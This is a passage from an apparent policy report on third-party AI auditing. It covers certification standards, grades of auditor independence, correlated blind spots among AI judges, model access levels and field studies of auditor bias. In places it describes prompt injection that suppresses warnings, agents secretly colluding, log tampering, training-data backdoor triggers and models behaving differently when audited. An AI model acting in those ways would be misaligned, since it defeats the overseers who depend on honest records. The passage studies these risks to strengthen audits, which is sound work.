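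The standard is clearer about feedback than ForHumanity's manual. An auditor may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. The certifying body may also look at a client before the audit, but only to determine the scope and whether the client is ready. It may teach public courses on AI management systems if they use only generic, publicly available information, but it may not train a client's staff in-house.

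The audit team needs technical competence in AI. An annex sets rules for how long an audit should take, which makes it harder for certifying bodies to win clients by offering quick audits. Each certifying body also needs insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' revenue. A note to this rule excludes product liability, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a certified vendor's software probably could not claim compensation from that insurance.

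The British Standards Institution (BSI) presented the standard as a way to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors, Quinn reported for the news site Digit. BSI also sells certification, so it benefits if customers avoid less established competitors. ISO (2025) expects accreditation bodies to use the standard when they assess certifiers, but a firm that never seeks accreditation can ignore it. The standard will therefore keep unchecked vendors out only if customers insist on accredited certificates.

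### Europe's harmonised standards

European standards can have a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn a law's general requirements into technical ones. As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission then reviews the resulting standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume they comply with the legal requirements it covers.

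EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard for the AI Act that has taken effect. It sets out the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management standard, and a provider that follows it gains no presumption that its system is accurate or secure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything".

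The other standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed. In October 2025 they adopted an emergency measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft now goes out for comment in a stage called the enquiry, and if the outcome is positive, the standards bodies skip the usual formal vote. They leave any comments for the next version of the standard.

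The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, both entered enquiry in May 2026. The logging draft has a listed publication date of May 2027. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It directs developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

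European Union legislators responded to the delays by postponing the obligations for high-risk systems. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, these obligations apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

How the standards are made has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process was, and in November 2026 she asked for improvements (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for audits because the committees are writing criteria with legal force, and people who might be harmed by a high-risk system have an interest in how strict those criteria are.

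### Who is qualified to judge

Customers have no single qualification to look for in an AI auditor. BABL AI and ForHumanity each certify individuals. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training. A certificate may show that someone has studied the subject, but not that their firm is free of conflicts of interest or checks its own work.

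Accreditation is meant to cover the firm, and is easiest where the firm's task is well defined, as it now is for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An accreditation body would find it harder to assess a firm that audits the behaviour of individual systems, because there are few agreed criteria. Aviation is well ahead of AI in this respect. Davis and colleagues note that third-party auditors working under the US aviation regulator's certification regime must complete specific training in quality management.

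According to Brown, the firms that best understand AI often have little training in assurance, and experienced assurance firms often lack the technical knowledge. Brown would keep the accountants' existing rules on independence, evidence and quality control within firms, and focus on adding AI expertise. This would save years of work, but those rules were developed for subjects that, unlike a language model, mostly stay the same between examinations.

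The UK government is trying to build an auditing profession before it requires audits. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, it committed £11 million to an innovation fund and, as Brown describes it, convened a consortium to prepare for a code of ethics and a skills framework. Two months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had argued that a few consultancies should not come to control the field. The two aims may conflict. Demanding entry requirements should keep out incompetent auditors, but large consultancies can afford the training and paperwork more easily than a three-person firm that specialises in testing hiring software.

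### Standards first or mandates first

In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published an early survey of who was auditing AI systems and how. They found that standards for evaluating AI systems were minimal at best, according to the summary in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. The same summary cites a later study by Schiff and colleagues, who saw practice beginning to converge on the EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary risk management framework. Both are still too broad to specify what an auditor should test.

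A scoping review that Davis and colleagues published in August 2026 covers audits of how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system fits its surroundings. The team searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and included 58, with more than 28 audit approaches among them. The approaches were aimed at 33 qualities. The average document covered seven, and one covered 18. Technical performance was the most common, at 69%, followed by transparency at 57%. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

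The 28 approaches include scorecards, simulations, plug-ins and mobile apps, so they are not 28 rival standards. The team excluded standards issued by ISO and the engineering body IEEE, and its search predates ISO/IEC 42006 and EN 18286. Most of the documents are academic, and academics are rewarded for proposing something new, so commercial auditors may agree with each other more than this literature suggests. Still, the review found that many documents measured a model's accuracy and treated the result as the performance of the whole system, a problem that more standards alone would not solve.

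People who want standards before mandates argue that compulsory audits are of little use without agreed criteria, because companies pay for audits that nobody can compare and can shop around for a lenient reading of the law. Europe's experience offers some support for this. Under the Digital Services Act, large online platforms had to undergo audits before there were criteria for judging how their algorithms behaved, and Brown reports that each audit firm had to devise its own. In a recital to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed both late standards and delays in setting up national authorities for making compliance more burdensome than expected. Virginia's legislature acted cautiously. Before deciding whether to set up a scheme for independent verifiers, it ordered a study in April 2026 to consider whether measurable indicators of risk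 exist.

The opposing view is that detailed standards get written only when somebody needs them. EN 18286 exists because the Commission requested standards for a planned law, and its full title includes the words "EU AI Act regulatory purposes". Finance developed in a similar order. Britain required audited accounts in 1844, while America's PCAOB dates only from 2002. ISO/IEC 42001 is a counterexample, since it appeared before the AI Act became law. But it lets each organisation decide which risks are acceptable, and an international committee can probably agree on that more easily than on a minimum selection ratio.

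The European experience supports passing the mandate early and setting a late start date. The prospect of a law got the drafting started, and most of the trouble came from deadlines that assumed the standards would be ready on time. This single case does not show what would have happened without the Act. Deadline pressure also has a drawback, because the 2025 emergency measure allows a standard to take effect before its drafters have dealt with the comments on it.

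A law that requires audits before the standards are ready can at least make auditors publish their criteria and methods, as NTIA recommends. A customer comparing two hiring products whose vendors both passed an audit could then see whether each audit tested the product's selection rates or only reviewed the vendor's meeting minutes.

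## Models of auditor independence, access and evidence

ForHumanity's 12-month rule, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and ISO/IEC 42006 all define an auditor's independence by who employs and pays them and what else their firm has sold. But an auditor could meet all of these requirements and still check a company's AI with the same language model the company uses, or rely on logs that the company can rewrite.

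Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that classifying audits only as independent or not is too coarse. They consider audits of AI agents (systems that plan, use software tools and act with little supervision) and audits in which an agent does some of the checking. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components in common | What protects the evidence |
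|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | Nothing: it is the agent's own account |
| **1** | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but common tools, filters or hosting | The agent cannot edit the logs, but its operator or provider can |
| **2** | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a common cloud | Signatures and an outside witness expose later changes |
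| **3** | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No common machine-learned component, and a separate route to the data | Protected hardware also exposes records that the provider invented from the start |

Suppose the hiring-software company sells an agent that reads applications, ranks them and sends rejections. An outside audit firm that the company pays would get a 2 for control. If the firm checked the rankings with an identical agent on the same hosting, it would get a 0 for common components. Logs on the company's own server would get a 1 for evidence.

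The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, here 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that a company seeking an undeserved clean opinion needs only one weak point. An auditor under the company's control will sign anything, an auditor with the same AI will tend to overlook what the company overlooked, and false records can support any conclusion. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it runs the auditee's model on the auditee's account of events. A company that will not disclose its AI components can score no higher than 1 on the scale that covers them. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the opinion.

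That scale matters only where auditors rely on AI, because a human who checks the work by hand shares no AI components with the auditee. Some firms may not know how much difference their tools make. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, which found that the six largest UK audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

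### When the auditor has the same blind spots

The case for separate AI components rests on a standard piece of probability. Let pA be the chance that the auditee misses a fault and pB the chance that the auditor misses it. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss the fault is

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

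If the company and the auditor each miss 20% of faults, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. The chance that both miss a fault is 0.04 with no correlation, 0.12 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.20 at ρ = 1. Out of 100 faults, the company misses 20. An auditor with unrelated blind spots would find 16 of those, one with a correlation of 0.5 would find 8, and one with identical blind spots would find none, even if the auditor is honest.

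Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair among n auditors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent auditors. Ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count for 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Even a thousand would count for slightly less than 2, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

Real AI systems do make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The judges came from seven model families, so using models from different vendors had not made them independent. They were not auditing, though, and auditors' misses could be more or less correlated than theirs.

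People working separately also make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Reliability theorists attribute such joint failures to some inputs being hard for everyone. A human auditor might therefore misread the same unusual CV as the hiring software, and switching to a different AI model would not remove that kind of error.

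Ghanem and Al-Bander want the top grade to require fixed-rule checks on the points that matter most, alongside AI from several vendors. Recalculating the hiring company's selection rates is one such check. It needs only arithmetic, and anyone with the records can repeat it.

### Where the figure of 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a model with assumed parameters, not from measurement.

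In their example, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to re-check a purchasing agent, working from the provider's logs. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a cause common to both agents.
2. The second agent therefore catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed.
3. The internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%.

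The figure covers two kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning, and a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The model's detection rate is zero for two other faults, an operator rewriting the log and the agents secretly coordinating, because of the assumption that an auditor cannot find them in logs that someone could have altered.

When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the 90% and the 60% within a range they considered plausible, the result fell between 2.0% and 15.7%. A bigger problem is that the human auditors in the model cannot find anything themselves. They can only pass on, or fail to pass on, what the second agent finds. The name "conventional internal audit" is therefore misleading, because a real internal auditor might telephone the supplier about a duplicate invoice, or notice that a rewritten log disagrees with the bank statement.

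In the model, changing the auditor's AI and evidence can also improve detection more than changing the auditor's employer. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model family and tamper-evident records detects 8.9% of the kind of fault it is worst at finding. An internal team with different AI and the strongest evidence detects 51.6%. This comparison depends partly on the assumption that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and a paid outside firm reports 90%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose those values themselves rather than taking them from experiments on how payment sways auditors.

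Those results also show a weakness in the lowest-grade rule. The internal team has an overall grade of 1 because of who controls it, yet its detection rate is 51.6%, compared with 45.8% for an audit graded 2 on every scale. The three scales have no common unit, so a 1 for control is not necessarily as bad as a 1 for evidence. Averaging the grades would be worse. Across all 64 possible combinations, the average overstated the protection in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Anyone comparing two audits should ask for all three grades.

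The model has no penalty for false alarms either, so an auditor who flagged every transaction would look perfect. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors who have measured their own detection rate to publish their false-alarm rate beside it. They also propose planting known faults in test agents to replace the assumed values with measured ones. The argument for separate AI components is sound, but its practical importance is unknown until those values are measured.

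### How much the auditor can see

An auditor's independence and access are separate. A hiring company's internal auditors may be able to open every file, but they still answer to its chief executive. A journalist who submits invented CVs to the company is independent of it but sees only which ones get through.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. The hiring examples below are hypothetical.

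| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in auditing the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Can send inputs and read outputs | Submit the same CV under a man's and a woman's name |
| **Grey-box** | Also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close a rejected CV came to passing |
| **De facto white-box** | Can run any analysis on the model's internals, but cannot copy its parameters | Test remotely whether the model has worked out an applicant's sex |
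| **White-box** | Has the full model, including its parameters | Run the same test without going through the company's interface |
| **Outside-the-box** | Sees how the company built and uses the system: data, code, documents, internal test results | Find out whose past hiring decisions the model learned from |

Outside-the-box access is about context, so an auditor could have it in combination with any of the others.

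The main argument against relying on queries alone is that they can reveal a fault but cannot show that there is none, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Suppose someone had tampered with the hiring software's training data so that a certain phrase in a CV guaranteed a high score. An auditor sending ordinary CVs would almost certainly never include that phrase. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, and use this to guide the search. This is more likely to find the phrase than guessing, though it may still miss it.

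Casper and colleagues also note that a company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model for its reasons does not solve this, because the reasons it gives often do not match how it reached the decision. An auditor limited to queries also cannot examine a model separately from its filters. A harmful ability may remain behind a filter, or return after someone retrains the model on a few examples. An auditor who is allowed to retrain the model can look for such abilities directly.

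One of their examples is a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for a pattern in sample conversations, but one with access to the internals can test whether a classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal state. If no classifier can, the model has little to base different treatment on, which is stronger evidence against flattery than any number of sample conversations.

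Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as those that use internal information. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models using open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. Still, the basic point about the limits of querying is hard to dispute, and it leads to the paper's most practical recommendation, that auditors report what access they had. Otherwise a shallow audit may lead the public to trust a system more than the work justifies.

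### The case for starting with queries

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and full access often unnecessary. An auditor who sees only the training data cannot tell how the finished system behaves, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Querying the finished model provides evidence about that particular system. It also exposes fewer trade secrets, costs less and lets the auditor reuse the same test after the developer rebuilds the model.

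They agree that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights earlier might have asked the company to justify them.

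Cen and Alur work out how much further access an auditor needs by treating an audit as a statistical test that, like a trial, starts from a presumption. If the audit presumes that the hiring company treats women and men alike, the auditor needs evidence strong enough to overturn that presumption. If the software recommends 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the gap could easily be due to chance, but the same percentages among 10,000 men and 10,000 women almost certainly could not. If the law instead presumed unequal treatment until the company proved otherwise, the company would struggle to do so with only 100 applicants of each sex. Legislators therefore have to choose the presumption and the tolerable error rate before anyone can say how much evidence is enough.

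Neither paper considers queries sufficient for every purpose, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. The access an auditor needs depends largely on the claim under audit. Queries and good records may be enough to check that last year's selection ratio was at least 0.8. Checking that the software contains no hidden trigger requires access to its internals, and checking that the company tested every release requires access to the company's files.

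Cen and Alur go too far in saying that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. The developer could give the auditor one version of the model and its customers another. A system may also behave differently during an audit, as some Volkswagen cars did when their software detected an emissions test.

### Security, trade secrets and time

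Companies have real reasons to limit access. A leaked copy of a model gives away an expensive product, and details of its safety filters can help people get around them. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, because people can use output probabilities to work out part of a model's internal structure. The law sometimes supports the company. Cen and Alur cite a California privacy statute that does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets in their risk assessments.

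Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards. Auditors can use an interface that runs their analyses on the company's servers, so the model never leaves them. They can work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can impose confidentiality, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's staff may be a greater risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

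These measures do not protect the auditor's own secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a company hosting the interface could record every test the auditor runs. It could then train the next version on the test questions, and a good score would no longer mean much. Some companies promise certain customers that they will not keep such data, but an auditor may be unable to verify this. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call this a "mutual privacy" problem, because each side needs information that the other has reason to withhold.

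A neutral intermediary could see everything and pass on only what the developer and evaluator each need, though both would have to trust it. Secrecy can also weaken an evaluation. After one early outside evaluation, the AI company Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than give developers more information about the tests, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering known problems.

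Technology may eventually reduce the need for trust. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site audits for security, but expect governments to resist letting foreign inspectors near sensitive systems. They therefore review ways to work remotely:

- **Computing on encrypted data** would let an auditor run tests without ever seeing the model, but it was far from usable on modern language models.
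- **Protected hardware** shields the model and the tests even from whoever operates the machine. Tlaie and Farrell considered it the most promising way to keep the model and data private, but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs** let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Nobody had shown that they would work for the largest systems.

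More than a year later, Ghanem and Al-Bander still judged that cryptographic proof of what a frontier model had computed was not ready for routine use. Controlled interfaces, secure rooms and contracts are more practical for now, and none of them requires new science.

An auditor with deep access to a model also needs enough time to use it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) therefore consider access to the model, information about it and time separately. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep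 changing the model while the evaluators work on an older version.

The code also calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information, perhaps for a minor update
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information, for a significant jump in capability
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release a model depends on the result

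These levels describe the access an evaluator receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That is weak support for AL3, since a company's willingness to allow a week of queries doesn't show that it would gain from opening up its whole model.

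### Authentic records can still be incomplete

Signatures and outside witnesses can show that nobody has altered a record. They cannot show that the record includes everything the auditor needs.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the hiring software. It cannot read the CVs of 50 men and 200 women, perhaps because they list foreign qualifications in an unfamiliar format. These applicants are never considered or logged. The log shows 285 of the remaining 950 men advancing, or 30%, and 192 of the remaining 800 women, or 24%. Every entry is authentic, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. Among all applicants, the rates are 28.5% for men and 19.2% for women, and the ratio is 0.67.

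Protecting the log against tampering would not reveal this, but an auditor might discover it by comparing the log with a count from another source, such as the confirmation emails sent to applicants.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report a case from Certisyn, a company that verifies web pages by recording a digital fingerprint of their contents. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 public addresses in its register because its software might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would accept. A fingerprint of a cut-off page is genuine, but it covers only the part that was read.

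Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching three statements to every record that an audit conclusion depends on: whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. If these are missing, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what was observed. They keep these statements separate from the evidence grade because a record can be complete but forged, or authentic but partial.

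The statements would help with the hiring log only if the company knew about the unread CVs and admitted leaving them out. Auditors therefore also need the freedom to look beyond the records they were promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting them adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge. An auditor who found 250 more confirmation emails than log entries could then ask to see the program that reads the CVs.

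## Experiments and field studies of what sways auditors

Ghanem and Al-Bander had to guess how much payment sways an auditor. The strongest causal evidence on auditor independence comes from a randomised trial at polluting factories in India.

Three things must hold for its result to carry over to AI audits. Someone else must be able to repeat the auditor's measurement and get a comparable answer, which is feasible for a hiring tool's selection rates but much harder for a judgment that risk management is "adequate". Auditors must be able to find the truth, so that the main problem is whether they will report it. And a regulator or customer must act on a bad report, or the auditee has little reason to change.

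### The trial in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports.

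*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

The trial ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers kept 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed four things:

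- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

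Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to pick one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

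The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%, but particle readings still bunched below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms signing up. A certified firm's reports depended on who had hired it and whether anyone would check them, which is a problem for any scheme that relies mainly on certifying trustworthy auditors.

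About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping those readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking the readings were genuine.

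Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power or water, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

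### Why nobody knows which change did the work

Every plant in the new system got the whole package. The trial can therefore show that the package worked, but not how much random assignment or the central fund contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately.

They argue that each part would have been weak alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, the threat of back-checks would have to outweigh the business auditors gain from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee could not afford to take the measurements.

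The evidence on individual parts of the new system is limited and non-experimental. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. No such jump occurred under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also matter, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise check.

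The Gujarat results are not evidence that a central fund for AI audits would succeed if companies still chose their auditors and the government checked none of the work. Copying all of the Gujarat reforms would not be simple either. A new auditor can learn to sample waste water at an unfamiliar plant in a day, but might need months to learn how a large AI company builds and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where start-up costs are high.

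By their rough estimate, the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions and that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as back-checkers who start colluding with auditors.

### Bias that people do not notice in themselves

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied whether people who are trying to be accurate still favour the side they work for. This problem is less obvious than an auditor knowingly reporting a made-up reading.

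Their first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they were advising an outside investor. Those acting as the company's auditor approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those advising an investor. The figures the auditors worked out themselves also leaned towards the company, but that difference could have been due to chance.

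These auditors may have been unusually careful. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company. The agents first advised their clients openly. Each agent then estimated the company's value in writing for only the experimenter to see, and earned an extra $3 if the estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. In these private estimates, the sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

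The researchers also varied the agents' pay, giving some a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains and some the prospect of more work from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. This does not show that money is harmless, because the study had only 56 agents across six conditions and the sums were a few dollars.

In a third experiment, the researchers paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed to favour them less than the others did, but this difference, too, could have been due to chance.

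The agents knew that their role had affected them, but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had earlier used the term "moral seduction" for a theory of why professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

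The agents in the last two experiments started out as advocates, which auditors are not supposed to be. The closest parallel in AI is a consultant who helps a company prepare for an audit and later audits it. ForHumanity requires a 12-month gap between the two jobs. The agents switched roles within a single session, so the experiments cannot show whether a year is long enough for the bias to fade. The first experiment is a better guide for an auditor who has never advised the client, and its effect was smaller.

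Moore and colleagues conclude that removing partisan allegiances "may be the only way to eliminate conflict of interest". They doubt that legal penalties help much, since people cannot correct a bias they do not know they have. But their experiments tested neither punishment nor review by a second examiner. The Gujarat trial gives more reason to think that checks and incentives help, although it also changed who hired the auditor.

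### What this means for disclosure

A common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. An audit report might state that the auditee paid the fee, or that the auditor's firm also sells software to the auditee. Readers then have to decide how far to discount the conclusion, and the auditor cannot tell them. In the second experiment, correcting the buyers' agents' estimates by the amount of bias the agents admitted to would still have left the estimates about $4 million too low.

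Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may feel morally licensed to give more biased advice, according to a summary in Decision Science News. The research concerned advisers rather than auditors, and Cain argues in a dissertation that the problem may vary in severity between organisations. The valuation experiments did not test disclosure.

Removing an auditor's conflict of interest is much better than disclosing it, but disclosure is still worth requiring. A customer can use it to avoid a conflicted auditor, and a regulator can use it to decide which audits to repeat.

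### Who pays, who comes back and who is trained

Clothing brands and other companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Violations that auditors miss can be deadly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a labour standard forbidding such hazards.

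Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain their results. They also allowed for how often each factory had already been audited, because later audits tend to report fewer violations.

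| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more training course | About 0.14 more per audit |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | About 0.35 more per audit |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

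Experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference, so training in how to audit may be more useful than general education.

These results are correlations. The researchers did not choose who paid for the audits, and nobody recounted the violations, so a shorter list might mean a lenient auditor or a better-run factory. For example, if buyers tended to make suppliers pay once conditions had improved, audits paid for by suppliers would find fewer violations even if every auditor was honest. Interviews at the auditing company make such explanations somewhat less likely, because buyers usually decided who paid, apparently without regard to the factory's record, and the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. Short and colleagues still accept that they cannot rule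 out other explanations.

The 8% gap and the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The Gujarat experiment changed four features of an already badly corrupted system, while the factory study isolates one. The factories also seem to have had less say over who audited them than the Gujarat plants did. Paying an auditor may give a company less influence if it can't also replace the auditor, though neither study tests this directly.

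The finding on repeat visits somewhat supports rotating individual auditors, but a returning auditor was associated with only 0.3 fewer violations, about the same difference as two training courses. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and that limit alone had not kept its auditors honest.

### Planting faults in AI models

None of the studies described so far tested how much access an auditor needs. Researchers test this for AI by planting a fault in a model and seeing who can find it.

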